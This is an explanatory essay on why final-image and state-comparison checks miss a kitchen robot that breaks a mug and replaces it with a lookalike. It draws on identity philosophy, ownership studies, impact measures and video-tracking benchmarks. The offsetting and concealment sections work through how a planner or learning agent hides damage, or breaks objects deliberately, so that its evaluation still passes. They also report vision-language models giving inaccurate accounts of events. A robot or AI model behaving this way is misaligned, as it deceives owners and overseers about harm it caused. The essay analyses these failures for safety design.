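Changing the label alone would only partly solve this. If runs with a cracked mug counted as failures, their frames would no longer serve as examples of progress. But Mylonas and Spyropoulos also train on failed runs, ranking their frames by how close the current adapter places them to frames from successful runs. A cracked mug on the shelf would be very close to a whole mug on the shelf, so it would still rank high. The training would need pairs that show a whole and a cracked mug at the same stage of the task, with the cracked one marked as worse, much as Cvejic and colleagues trained on objects and their lookalikes. In a kitchen experiment as large as the doorway one, someone would have to check 6,121 runs for cracked mugs.

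## When replacing an object with a lookalike is a harm

After the run with the broken mug, a check of the shelf for cracked mugs would find nothing wrong because the replacement is whole, but the household has still lost a mug. It is less clear whether the swap adds to that harm or makes up for it. A waiter who replaces a guest's water glass with another of the same kind does the guest no harm, but a jeweller who keeps a customer's ring and returns an identical one does harm the customer.

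### The same mug and a mug exactly like it

"The same mug" can mean a mug that exactly resembles another (qualitative identity) or the very same object (numerical identity). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) describes numerically identical things as "one thing and not two". Two mugs from the same box are nearly identical qualitatively, but not numerically. A mug that loses its handle is still numerically the same mug, although it looks different. Some changes end an object's existence. In an example that the encyclopedia uses to explain Aristotle, a house survives a coat of paint but not a fire that leaves only ashes. Smashing a mug into shards is closer to burning the house than to painting it.

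A final-image check measures only resemblance, so at best it can penalise a robot for cracking a mug, which changes how the mug looks but leaves the original in place. It can't penalise a robot for breaking the mug and replacing it with a different one that looks the same.

At any one moment, the two kinds of identity and mere visual likeness are related as follows:

$$a = b \;\Rightarrow\; a \sim b \;\Rightarrow\; a \approx b$$

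Here $a = b$ means that $a$ and $b$ are one object, $a \sim b$ that they are exactly alike, and $a \approx b$ that they look alike to the camera. The first arrow follows from Leibniz's Law, which says that if $a$ and $b$ are one object, they share every property. Neither arrow works in reverse for household objects. Two bottles can look alike but contain different pills, and two mugs can be exactly alike without being the same mug.

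A perfect copy of a cup has all the cup's intrinsic properties but not its past. By the encyclopedia's rough test, a property is extrinsic if an object can have it only when something else exists, apart from the object and its parts. Being round is intrinsic, while having belonged to someone's grandmother is extrinsic because it requires a grandmother.

Goods are interchangeable, or fungible, when a person who is owed one has no reason to prefer any particular one. Litres of petrol and eggs of the same grade are interchangeable for almost everyone. But whether goods are interchangeable can depend on the person and the purpose. Any ten-pound note will do for a shopper, but not for a detective who needs the note from a robbery.

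A goal image does not show whether the user wants that exact object or would accept a lookalike. A photograph of a white mug on a shelf could mean either "put this mug there" or "put a mug like this there". An instruction in words could specify which.

### Six swaps and four answers

The effect of a swap is the difference between the world with the substitute in place and the world as it would have been with the original there. A swap can matter because the substitute has different properties that the image doesn't show, because it has a different history or owner, or because the swap moved a loss outside the image. If none of these applies, the swap makes no difference that matters.

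| Swap | What differs | Answer | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sets out one supermarket glass instead of another from the same box, and both stay whole | Nothing that anyone has reason to care about | No difference that matters | Nothing is wrong |
| The robot replaces an heirloom cup with a perfect copy | The copy never belonged to the family | History | Only the return of the original |
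| The robot replaces a medicine bottle with one that holds other pills | The pills | Hidden properties | The right pills, in any bottle |
| The robot exchanges two patients' identical sample tubes | Each place holds blood from the wrong person | History, usually with hidden properties | Exchanging them again, or correcting the records |
| The robot replaces a phone with one of the same model | The owner's photographs, messages and accounts are missing | Hidden properties | Copying the data across |
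| The robot replaces a broken mug with one from a neighbour's cupboard | The mug belongs to the neighbour, who has one fewer | Ownership, and a loss moved out of the picture | The neighbour's agreement |

A chemist could tell the two medicine bottles apart without knowing anything about them. No examination could distinguish the heirloom from its perfect copy, because they differ only in their history. Copying the data makes the new phone as useful as the old one, but whoever has the old phone may be able to read the owner's messages, which are still on it.

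Swapping the tubes leaves nothing broken, used up or missing, but it is harmful because the laboratory will report each patient's result under the other's name. If both patients are healthy, both reports will be correct by luck and nobody will suffer, just as nobody is hurt when a robot's knife passes a child's face without touching it. If only one is ill, that patient may go untreated while the other gets a treatment they don't need.

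Whether replacing a supermarket glass is a harm depends on whether one has broken. If the robot drops a glass and takes an identical one from the cupboard, the glass on the table is as good as the original, but the household has one fewer glass.

An object's history sometimes matters because it is evidence of a hidden property. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) describes an experiment that offered children two identical foods, one of which appeared to have been sneezed on or licked. Three- and four-year-olds treated the two alike, but five- and six-year-olds ate much more of the clean one. They had a practical reason to care about the food's past, since the food might carry germs. People value the past of the plain white bag that Neil Armstrong used on the Moon, another of the paper's examples, for its own sake. Testing the food could in principle remove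 the concern about germs, but finding that the material of Armstrong's bag is ordinary would not make another bag as good.

### Does a perfect replacement make the breakage harmless?

The argument that it does can be set out in four steps.

1. Before the run the owner had a white mug, and after the run the owner has one.
2. The new mug is like the old one in every respect that matters to the owner.
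3. A breakage harms the owner only if it leaves the owner worse off in some respect that matters to them.
4. Therefore the breakage did not harm the owner.

In everyday practice, people accept an equivalent as full compensation for ordinary goods. A customer who breaks a glass in a café can pay for a new one, and the café doesn't complain that it has a different glass. Many owners would also tell a kitchen robot in advance to take another mug if it breaks one.

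The same practice also counts against the conclusion. The customer pays because the café has lost something, so compensation presupposes a harm. Payment leaves the café no worse off than before, but the customer still broke a glass. Similarly, a company that wants to know how often its robot drops things has to count the run with the broken mug, whatever happens afterwards.

The first step counts only the mug on the shelf, but where the substitute came from also matters. Suppose a household owns six identical mugs worth £4 each, and its robot breaks one and puts another of the six in its place. The household now owns five. If the robot instead buys a new mug with the owner's money, the owner has six mugs and £4 less. The manufacturer bears the loss if it pays for the new mug, and a neighbour bears it if the robot takes one of theirs. In every case the broken mug is still lost, and the source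 of the replacement only determines who bears that loss.

The café and kitchen cases differ in consent. The café knows about the broken glass and can refuse the money, but an owner who doesn't know about the swap can't accept or refuse it. The neighbour has even less say. Adults decide who owns an object more by its history than by its appearance (Gelman, Manczak and Noles, 2012, *The non-obvious basis of ownership*), so the neighbour's mug doesn't become the household's just because it looks like the one that broke.

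*Identical but not interchangeable* (2016) reports three experiments with 312 preschool children and concludes that children see ownership rights as attached to individual objects, and not only as protection against being left with nothing. In one experiment, a character took one of two identical objects and left the other for a peer. The children found this acceptable if he took his own object but not if he took the peer's. In another, the children thought it acceptable for a character whose property had been taken to take it back, but not to take an identical object belonging to the person who had wronged her.

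These experiments measure children's judgments, which can be mistaken or too strict. Adults who accidentally swap identical umbrellas may laugh about it and keep them. They can do so because both know about the swap and neither objects, whereas the robot's owner never had a chance to consent.

The owner's mistaken belief also causes problems. If the robot sweeps up the shards too, she thinks nothing has broken, so she doesn't buy another mug or complain to the manufacturer, and she may let the robot handle her best china. This can happen even if the robot doesn't intend to deceive her.

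The invented figures from the 1,000 runs show how long such a belief could last. If the robot shelves one mug a day and breaks a mug in one of every 20 runs, a household with six identical mugs has enough spares to cover the first five breakages. A final-image check would pass all five. The owner would learn about the problem only after the sixth, on average after 120 days, when no mugs were left.

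A mistaken belief doesn't always make a swap harmful. Gelman and Echelbarger quote a parenting website's advice to buy an identical spare of a child's favourite toy and switch the two occasionally, so that both smell and feel the same. Most people would probably consider this a kindness. The parents have authority to decide for the child, know about the swap and have lost nothing by it. Like the child, the owner of the kitchen robot doesn't know about the swap, and she hasn't chosen anyone to decide for her.

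### The children and the copying machine

The remaining objection is to the second step, that the new mug matches the original in every respect that matters. Owners may care which object they have, not only what it is like. The best-known evidence for this is *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), by the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom.

Researchers showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy any object. It was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen put the replicas in, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. The children could then choose between the original and the copy. Some had brought an attachment object, such as the blanket or soft toy they took to bed every night.

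Significant Objects (2010), a website about the value of things, reports that 43 children chose the copy of an ordinary toy 62% of the time. Children were less willing to accept copies of their attachment objects. Women's Health Today's *The comfort of childhood toys and attachment* (2017) reports that four strongly attached children refused to let the machine copy their object, and that 13 of the 18 who agreed rejected the copy, so 17 of 22 kept the original.

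These numbers come from secondhand accounts, which disagree in places. The university's announcement reports that a quarter of the children refused copying, but 4 of 22 is 18%. The groups were also small. If 18 children chose at random, 13 or more would pick the original about 5% of the time. If refusals count as choosing the original, 17 or more of 22 would do so by chance less than 1% of the time. The abstract of Hood and Bloom's own paper supports the main contrast, that the children gave up a favourite toy for its duplicate more readily than they gave up an attachment object.

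A child might also reject the copy because she doubts that the machine works perfectly. The second study helps rule this out. Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of silver or that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but valued the Queen's goblet above any copy. If they had only distrusted the machine, they should have valued the copy of the silver goblet less than the original too.

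Later work supports the idea that history affects value, though it doesn't repeat the experiment with attachment objects. *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects* (Hartley, Colbourne and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with children aged 5 to 11. The children valued things made from cheap materials that had belonged to "famously good" people as highly as similar things made from expensive materials that had belonged to people who weren't famous. They valued attractive things less when those things had belonged to "famously bad" people. Older children were more sensitive to an object's past than younger ones, so children did not outgrow this way of valuing things between 5 and 11.

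In *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, Gelman and Davidson (2016) investigated how far the preference extends to ordinary possessions in a study of 36 three-year-olds. There is little evidence that children have special feelings for the things they own, apart from attachment objects and stuffed animals. According to Women's Health Today, attachment objects seem to be common only in cultures where children sleep alone. This fits the difference between the heirloom and the supermarket glass, and gives no reason to think that people mind which white mug is on the shelf.

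The evidence for adults is thinner. Hood told Live Science, in *Even Grown-Ups Need Security Blankets*, that most people would refuse to exchange a wedding ring for an indistinguishable replica, but the article gives no figures. In an experiment that Women's Health Today summarises, adults showed more unconscious stress when cutting up pictures of their own attachment objects than when cutting up pictures of an unfamiliar teddy bear.

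The owner of a ring can object to a perfect copy without believing that her ring has an essence. Her ring was at her wedding and the copy was not, which is a fact about its history. Hood and Bloom suggest that people treat an invisible "essence" in an object as if it were physically real. If she wanted the ring only for that essence, which it doesn't have, a defender of the replacement could argue that a copy deprives her of nothing. Gelman and Echelbarger draw a similar line between essence, which is inborn and common to a whole category, such as tigers, and history, which an individual object acquires. By their account, people do not think of cups as having essences, but a cup can have a history that matters.

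The children in these experiments knew about the copying, but the kitchen owner doesn't know about the swap, and she may drink from the replacement for years with as much pleasure as from the original. Whether the swap still harms her depends on what "matters to them" means in the third step of the argument. If only her experience counts, an undiscovered swap doesn't harm her, but if it also counts whether she has what she wants to have, she has lost the ring or the cup without knowing it. People who refuse an indistinguishable replica seem to hold the second view about their own things, since they expect the replica to look and feel the same.

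### Cohen's case for keeping the thing itself

Attachment explains why an owner would want one particular object. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a broader bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. This bias doesn't always depend on attachment. People may value a thing because of its special relation to them. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a collection containing the paper, calls this personal value. People may also value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value it contains. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

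A grandmother's cup has personal value. A finely made old bowl that nobody in the house cares about could have particular value but no personal value. Ordinary mugs are for holding tea, and Cohen's view gives little reason to prefer one to another.

In Cohen's hard cases, the replacement is better than the original, so keeping the original means giving something up. A lookalike is no better, so even a weak bias toward the original would favour leaving the old bowl in place over exchanging it for a perfect copy. Once the bowl is in pieces, the robot can no longer keep the original. Cohen's bias is therefore a reason not to risk the bowl, but it does not forbid putting a lookalike on the shelf afterwards. The objections to doing that come from consent and the owner's beliefs.

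Critics have tried to explain his cases without a special bias. Philosophy, et cetera (2008), a philosophy blog, compares the attitude to love. It argues that nobody wants a world in which they have better relationships with completely different people, but that this only shows that attachment can distort preferences, often in fortunate ways. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who always aims for the most value can explain many of the cases by counting historical significance as a source of value, which makes the copy worth less than the original and keeping the original the better choice. The paper concedes that the reason to preserve some things, especially historically significant ones, may still seem stronger than the reason to promote value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, accepts that the intuition needs an explanation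 and finds problems with two accounts, one based on existing value and the other on people's attitudes. He prefers a third, "object-affecting" account.

All of these views can explain why a robot in a kitchen should take care with an heirloom, whether because of attachment, history or the cup itself. They differ over the old bowl if it has no notable past and nobody is attached to it. On Cohen's view there is still a reason not to exchange it for a copy, while a critic who counts only attachment or historical significance would see none.

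Even on Cohen's view, other reasons can outweigh this one. In an earlier paper, which Harry (2007) discusses in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen declines to say how far it should guide practice when it conflicts with other considerations. A robot's designer therefore can't use his argument to decide whether sparing an old bowl is worth a route that takes ten seconds longer, or ten minutes longer.

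## Why state comparison and video can miss a swap

A photograph of the shelf cannot show whether the mug there is the household's own or a lookalike, and owners may care which it is even if the two are identical. A tester could instead compare full descriptions of the kitchen from before and after the run, or review a video of the run. Both methods can expose some swaps, but only if something keeps track of which mug is which.

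### Counting the changes between start and end

In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and it describes the world as a list of statements that are true or false, such as "the cupboard door is open". Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change that results from the plan and that the goal did not prescribe. The simplest way to limit side effects is to choose a change-minimising plan, which reaches the goal with the smallest possible value of

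$$d(\delta(s_0, \pi),\ s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the initial state, $\pi$ is the plan, $\delta(s_0,\pi)$ is the state after the plan, and $d$ is a distance between two states. In one version, $d$ is the number of statements whose truth changed although the goal did not require it. The distance depends only on the first and last states, so nothing that happens between them affects it.

Suppose a household has six identical mugs, one on the counter and five in the cupboard. The goal is a white mug on the shelf and a clear counter. The robot breaks the mug on the counter, sweeps up the shards and puts a mug from the cupboard on the shelf. The number of side effects that a state comparison counts depends on how the state describes mugs.

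| What the state lists | Side effects if the robot carries the mug safely | Side effects if it breaks and replaces the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds and places ("there are white mugs in the cupboard") | 0 | 0 |
| Kinds, places and numbers ("there are five white mugs in the cupboard") | 0 | 2 |
| Each mug by name, with its place and whether it is whole | 2 | 4 |

If the state records only the kinds of objects and their places, every statement has the same truth value after both runs, so the broken mug adds no penalty. If the state also records counts, "five mugs in the cupboard" becomes false and "four mugs in the cupboard" becomes true. If the robot takes the replacement from a neighbour, the penalty drops to zero again, unless the state also covers the neighbour's kitchen.

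The goal asks only for some white mug, so when the mugs have names, moving mug A counts as unrequested and even the safe run has two side effects. The broken mug adds two more. If the goal instead asks for mug A on the shelf, the run with the replacement fails.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs descriptions detailed enough to make the relevant distinctions, such as whether a vase is broken. They also note that people usually design these descriptions by hand for one task, often without the symbols to represent many side effects. A description can include a symbol for "broken" but have no names for individual mugs.

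Fewer changes also do not guarantee less harm. In one test problem, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which animals then cannot enter. An ordinary plan caused 17 unrequested changes and blocked all three goals assigned to a beaver and a raccoon. The plan with the fewest changes caused 13 and still blocked all three.

For such cases, Klassen and colleagues define a goal side effect, which occurs when another agent could reach a goal before the plan but not after it. A plan that minimised these effects cleaned up some of the oil and blocked only one of the three goals. In the kitchen, "serve tea to six guests in matching mugs" would become unreachable after the breakage. The measure can also count a neighbour's loss if the neighbour is one of the agents. But someone has to list the goals beforehand, and "drink from grandmother's cup" can become unreachable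 only in a description that distinguishes her cup from a copy. The measure also still depends only on the state in which the plan ends.

### Rewarding the robot for tasks that remain possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), developed a related idea for agents that learn from rewards. People may want the agent to do other tasks in the same place later, and an agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for every future task that is still possible:

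$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and the paper gives every possible goal state the same probability. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so tasks that need more steps count for less. $\beta$ sets the weight on future tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 for the last state and $1-\gamma$ for every earlier one.

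The reward therefore depends on the states along the way as well as the last one, but each term depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. If the state lists only the kind and place of each object, the broken mug has almost no effect on the reward. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the shards lie on the floor for ten steps, during which every future task would take ten steps longer. The value of future tasks is then about 10% lower during those steps, but each step has a weight of only 0.01, so the total loss is about 1%. The loss stops once a white mug is on the shelf and the floor is clean.

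If the state also counts mugs, the loss is permanent, because no later task can end with six whole mugs in the kitchen. Naming each object would also reveal the loss of a particular mug, but it would do less to prevent a robot from swapping two whole objects. A robot that has swapped two patients' sample tubes could still swap them back, so nearly every task remains possible and the reward hardly falls, even though the patients may get the wrong results.

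An earlier paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, shows why it matters whether a penalty counts options or compares them one by one. Empowerment is a measure of how many states an agent can reliably bring about. If an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, since it loses some options and gains others. Relative reachability, the paper's own measure, avoids this problem:

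$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\ R(b, x_i) - R(c, x_i)\}$$

Here $c$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline state used for comparison, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the possible states. $R(c, x_i)$ measures how easily the agent can reach $x_i$ from the current state, and $R(b, x_i)$ measures how easily it could do so from the baseline. Each state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty, and newly reachable states do not cancel it. Swapping sushi for a vase therefore adds a penalty. Swapping one white mug for another adds none if the state description doesn't name individual objects, because the same states are reachable before and after.

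### Allowing only listed kinds of change

Whitelisting evaluates each change as it happens. In TurnTrout's *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), the agent divides the scene into objects and estimates the probabilities of what each one is, such as 95% vase and 5% shards. When its actions shift these probabilities, it receives a penalty proportional to the shift, unless the change is on a list of permitted changes drawn from examples.

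In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, a learning agent with a whitelist caused no side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases.

This method suits the broken mug best of those covered here. If the robot sees the mug break, the object's probabilities shift from "mug" to "shards" and the penalty applies immediately. Putting a new mug on the shelf doesn't cancel it, because the penalty depends on the path. The robot also doesn't need an inventory of the kitchen.

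A video check needs footage of the breakage. TurnTrout describes an "object permanence" problem in which an agent sets something in motion, looks away, and later finds a "new" object in place of the old one. If a mug falls out of the robot's view and the robot next sees a whole mug on the shelf, it may mistake the two for one mug that never broke.

Swapping two intact lookalikes carries no penalty, even in full view, because neither object changes class. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive would also go unpenalised, because the drive would still be classed as a drive. TurnTrout also proposes replacing the classes with distances in a learned embedding, but two identical mugs should have nearly the same embedding.

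| Method | What the penalty or reward depends on | Mug broken and replaced | Two whole lookalikes exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | First and last state | No penalty unless the state counts or names mugs | No penalty unless the state names them |
| Future tasks | Each state on the way, with most weight on the last | Almost no loss unless the state counts or names mugs | Almost no loss, because the exchange is reversible |
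| Whitelisting | Each change in what the agent takes an object to be | Penalty if the agent observes the breakage | No penalty |

### Offsetting

State comparison can also give a robot a reason to hide damage. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe a similar incentive, called offsetting, in which an agent cancels an effect of its own actions to return the world to the baseline.

In one example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent keeps being penalized as long as the vase is safe. It therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. In the experiments, several versions of the penalty with this baseline produced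 this behaviour.

Suppose a robot breaks the mug at step 5 of 20 and loses 1 point for every step at which the kitchen differs from its baseline because of the breakage. It loses 16 points if it leaves the broken mug as it is, but only 4 if it has swept up and fetched a lookalike by step 9. If the state description doesn't identify objects by name or number, the lookalike ends the penalty just as a repair would.

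Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive with a stepwise baseline, which compares each new state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized once for each effect, when it causes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. In the vase world, the agent avoided offsetting under every penalty they tested with this baseline. In the mug case, the agent would be penalized when the mug breaks, and replacing the mug would not cancel the penalty. The penalty may be small, though, since a robot with spares in the cupboard loses few options when it breaks a mug.

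The stepwise baseline also has a drawback, which Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), describes in a later post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Undoing an effect is often the right thing to do. A robot that opens the front door to go to the store should close it on the way out, but under a stepwise baseline the open door has become the default, so the robot has no incentive to shut it. In the kitchen, it would likewise have no incentive to sweep up the shards.

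Vika suggests returning to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, and changing the task reward so that it covers every state in which the task remains done. This solves the conveyor belt problem, because the agent would now lose the reward by breaking the vase, but it doesn't solve the mug problem. A lookalike on the shelf satisfies the task reward and also brings the kitchen closer to its baseline, so the robot has two incentives to fetch one.

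All these penalties would work better on swaps if the state included a unique label for each mug. Identical mugs look the same to a camera, so software has to assign the labels at the start and track each mug on video as it moves.

### Following identical cups on video

In the shell game, a ball lies under one of three identical cups, someone shuffles the cups, and the viewer has to say where the ball is. No single frame contains the answer. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, March 2026) uses the game to test whether vision-language models can follow an object they can't identify by its appearance. The test, VET-Bench, has 50 computer-generated videos with cups and 50 with face-down cards. Each video shows three objects and five swaps and lasts about 12 seconds.

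All 16 leading models scored near 33%, which is what guessing would give. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 34%. Most models were almost perfect when nothing moved, but a single swap lowered their scores substantially. Even with only two objects, they did no better than chance.

This weakness was hidden in an older collection of real videos, where Gemini 3 Pro answered 80% of the cup-game questions correctly. Liu and Lee removed the videos in which the cups looked different, were transparent or never changed places, which left 65 videos with three identical cups. On these, the model scored 31%. Much of its earlier success must have come from appearance, which a good lookalike copies.

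Some of the models also wrote convincing but inaccurate accounts of what had happened. Gemini's models listed swaps in order and drew the correct conclusion from them, but named the wrong cups or described swaps that never took place. A written explanation from such a model is therefore weak evidence that a mug stayed the same.

### How many frames a second

Even a perfect tracker needs enough frames. Liu and Lee require that

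$$2d < \Delta$$

where $d$ is the furthest that any object moves between two consecutive frames and $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between any two objects. An object can be at most $d$ from its own previous position. Every other object started at least $\Delta$ away from that position, so after moving it is still at least $\Delta - d$ away. If $d$ is smaller than $\Delta - d$, the nearest object in the new frame is always the right one.

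Suppose two identical mugs stand side by side with their centres 10 centimetres apart, and the robot moves mugs at up to 50 centimetres a second. For the video to show which mug is which, each mug must move less than 5 centimetres between frames, so the camera has to record more than 10 frames a second. At 2 frames a second, a mug can move 25 centimetres between frames, and the pictures could look the same whether the mugs stayed put or changed places.

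Comparing the start and end states amounts to using a video with two frames. If the run lasts a minute, a mug could have moved 30 metres between those frames, and nothing in them shows whether the mug at the end is the same one as at the start.

### Writing the path down

Liu and Lee also trained a model that solved the game, starting from Molmo2, which has extensive training in following objects through video. When asked to track an object, Molmo2 can write out the object's coordinates every half second. But when asked where the queen of hearts ended up, it answered "left" or "right" without tracking the card, and its answers were about as accurate as guesses.

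The team trained the model to write the object's path before answering. In one example, the queen starts in the middle at a horizontal position of 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, moves to 750, returns to 500 and ends at 750, so the answer is "right". The training used 300 short texts with invented paths and no video, and took three minutes on one graphics card. Accuracy rose to 91%. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the written path jumped from the correct object to an identical one.

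A different model trained on the answers alone still had chance-level error after 60 passes through 500 videos. Liu and Lee offer a theoretical reason why intermediate steps help. Following five or more identical objects through a video of any length requires combining swaps in sequence, which a network of fixed depth probably can't do in a single pass. Their proof doesn't cover three cups, where shortcuts may exist.

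### Results with later models

Newer models score higher than the earlier near-chance results, but only when they reason in writing before they answer. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 100 videos with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and added cup videos with 16 swaps. They compared these models with Track, Then Bind, a system that calls separate tracking software, and with their own RecurrentVLM.

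| System | How it answers | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Directly | 30% | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Sol | After written reasoning | 84% | 92% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | After written reasoning | 96% | 100% | 34% |
| Molmo2, trained by Liu and Lee | After writing the path | 92% | 90% | 70% |
| Track, Then Bind | With tracking software | 100% | 100% | 83% |
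| RecurrentVLM | Directly | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Claude Opus 5.5 missed only two of the 50 short cup videos but fell back to chance when the videos had 16 swaps. Good results on a 12-second clip are therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a kitchen run that lasts several minutes.

Ye and colleagues studied why a model they had trained to answer directly had trouble with longer games. Using a simple classifier to read the ball's position from the model's layers, they found that the position appeared one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps. After about ten swaps, the model had no layers left. In RecurrentVLM, each attention layer takes its own earlier output as input for the next group of frames, so the model can update the ball's position any number of times. After training on games with at most 30 swaps, it was right in 99% of shell games with 50.

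This design keeps the latest position but loses details of earlier moments. A monitor built this way might correctly report where the original mug is now but not when the robot put it there. RecurrentVLM was also trained specifically on shell games, and the tests included no household scenes.

### A swap behind a closed door

In all of these videos, the cups or cards stay in view, so a viewer who follows the cup hiding the ball also follows the ball. Liu and Lee assume that a viewer can locate every object and that each object moves continuously from frame to frame. They name overlap, motion blur and objects that block each other as harder cases for future work.

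These assumptions fail in the kitchen example. The mug falls behind the counter and out of the frame, and some seconds later the arm reappears with a white mug in its gripper. The robot may have picked up the same mug, unharmed, from a rubber mat, or it may have taken another from the closed cupboard. The footage could be identical in both cases, so a viewer could not tell the two runs apart from the video or the final image.

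Neither a higher frame rate nor a better tracker would help, because the camera does not record the mug while it is out of sight. If the mug is out of sight for 6 seconds and the robot can move it at 50 centimetres a second, it may have travelled 3 metres. The condition $2d < \Delta$ then holds only if identical mugs are more than 6 metres apart, and most households keep theirs in one cupboard.

The shell game also begins and ends with the same three cups in view, so a tracker only has to match them up. In a kitchen, mugs the camera has never recorded can enter the scene, so a tracker also has to decide whether a mug that appears is one it has already tracked. When an old mug and a new one look the same, the tracker can only guess, perhaps from how long the gap lasted or how far away the cupboard is.

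A robot could also put the original mug into a cupboard in full view, close the door, and take out a similar mug from beside it a minute later. The video would show when the original went out of sight, but it would not show which mug came out unless the mug was marked or the cupboard's contents had been counted.

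## Whether planning makes invisible harm more likely

A planner searches many action sequences for one that its cost function scores as low-cost. If that function ignores a harm, nothing steers the search away from sequences that cause it. A run can then cause harm by accident because the world model did not predict it. Harm can also occur when harmful and harmless plans have the same cost and the choice between them depends on speed or chance. If visible harm raises the cost, the planner can lower it again by choosing a plan that hides the harm.

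The kitchen example can illustrate all three with invented penalties. Suppose the penalty depends only on the last view. It is 0 if the original mug or an identical one is on the shelf, and 5 if shards are in view.

### Accident

Suppose the planner can grip the mug by its handle or by its body. The world model predicts that both plans end with the mug on the shelf, so the planner gives both a perfect score. But the handle is greasy, and the mug slips and breaks outside the camera's view. The shelf is empty, and the planner is still trying to match its goal image. If another white mug is within reach, the planner will rate putting that one on the shelf as the best way to continue.

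After breaking the first mug, the robot puts a lookalike on the shelf, as it would if someone had taken the first one away. It doesn't need to predict the breakage and gains nothing from hiding it, but the run still gets a passing score.

A more thorough search can make accidents more common, because choosing the lowest predicted cost favours plans that the model wrongly rates as good. Suppose there are 100 candidate plans. Ninety are gentle and leave the mug slightly out of place, at a cost of 0.5. The other ten break the mug in view, at a cost of 5, but the model wrongly predicts a cost of 0 for one of them. A random choice would break the mug 10% of the time, but the planner would always pick the misjudged plan and break it. Replanning after each movement, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, corrects many such errors but cannot undo a breakage.

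### Indifference

Suppose the goal image shows a white mug on the shelf and an empty counter. The robot could carry the mug from the counter to the shelf in 20 seconds. In 12 seconds, it could instead push the mug off the counter, where it breaks outside the camera's view, and put an identical one on the shelf from a cupboard next to it. Both final images match the goal exactly, so the planner might choose either plan, even if the world model correctly predicts the breakage.

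A designer might add a small time penalty to settle such ties. At 0.01 per second, the penalty is 0.20 for carrying the mug and 0.12 for breaking it, so the robot now breaks the mug every time. If the cupboard is further away and the plan that breaks the mug takes 30 seconds, its penalty is 0.30 and the robot always carries the mug. A penalty on effort works the same way. Whether such a penalty protects the mug depends on the layout of the kitchen rather than the value of the mug.

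### Concealment

Suppose instead that the mug breaks in view of the camera. If the robot stops there, the cost of the last view is 5. Sweeping up the shards and putting an identical mug on the shelf takes 60 seconds and brings that cost back to 0.

| Price per second | Leave the shards | Sweep up and fetch a substitute | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Substitute |
| 0.02 | 5 | 1.2 | Substitute |
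| 0.05 | 5 | 3 | Substitute |
| 0.10 | 5 | 6 | Leave the shards |

With a price of $\lambda$ per second, a replacement that takes $t$ seconds and a visible harm that costs $c$, the substitute is the better plan when

$$\lambda t < c$$

Here that means any penalty below about 0.083. A designer who wants to protect the mugs might double the penalty for visible shards to 10, but this raises the limit to about 0.167 and makes the swap worthwhile in more cases. With the shard penalty at its original 5, a penalty of 0.10 prevents the swap, so the shards remain for a final-image check to detect, but it also penalizes slow, careful carrying more.

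The swap can also affect what the robot does before anything breaks. Suppose there is a penalty of 0.02 per second, and the robot can carry the mug carefully in 20 seconds and never break it, or quickly in 10 seconds and break it in view one time in ten. Both planners below have these odds, but only one plans far enough ahead to include the replacement.

| Way of carrying | Cost without foresight of the replacement | Cost with foresight of the replacement |
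|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fast | 0.20 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.32 |

The planner with the shorter planning horizon carries the mug carefully and breaks none, while the one with the longer horizon carries it fast and breaks about 100 mugs in 1,000 runs, all of which pass the final-image check. Replacing a broken mug reduces the loss from a breakage from 5 to 1.2, so carrying the mug carefully is no longer worth the extra 10 seconds.

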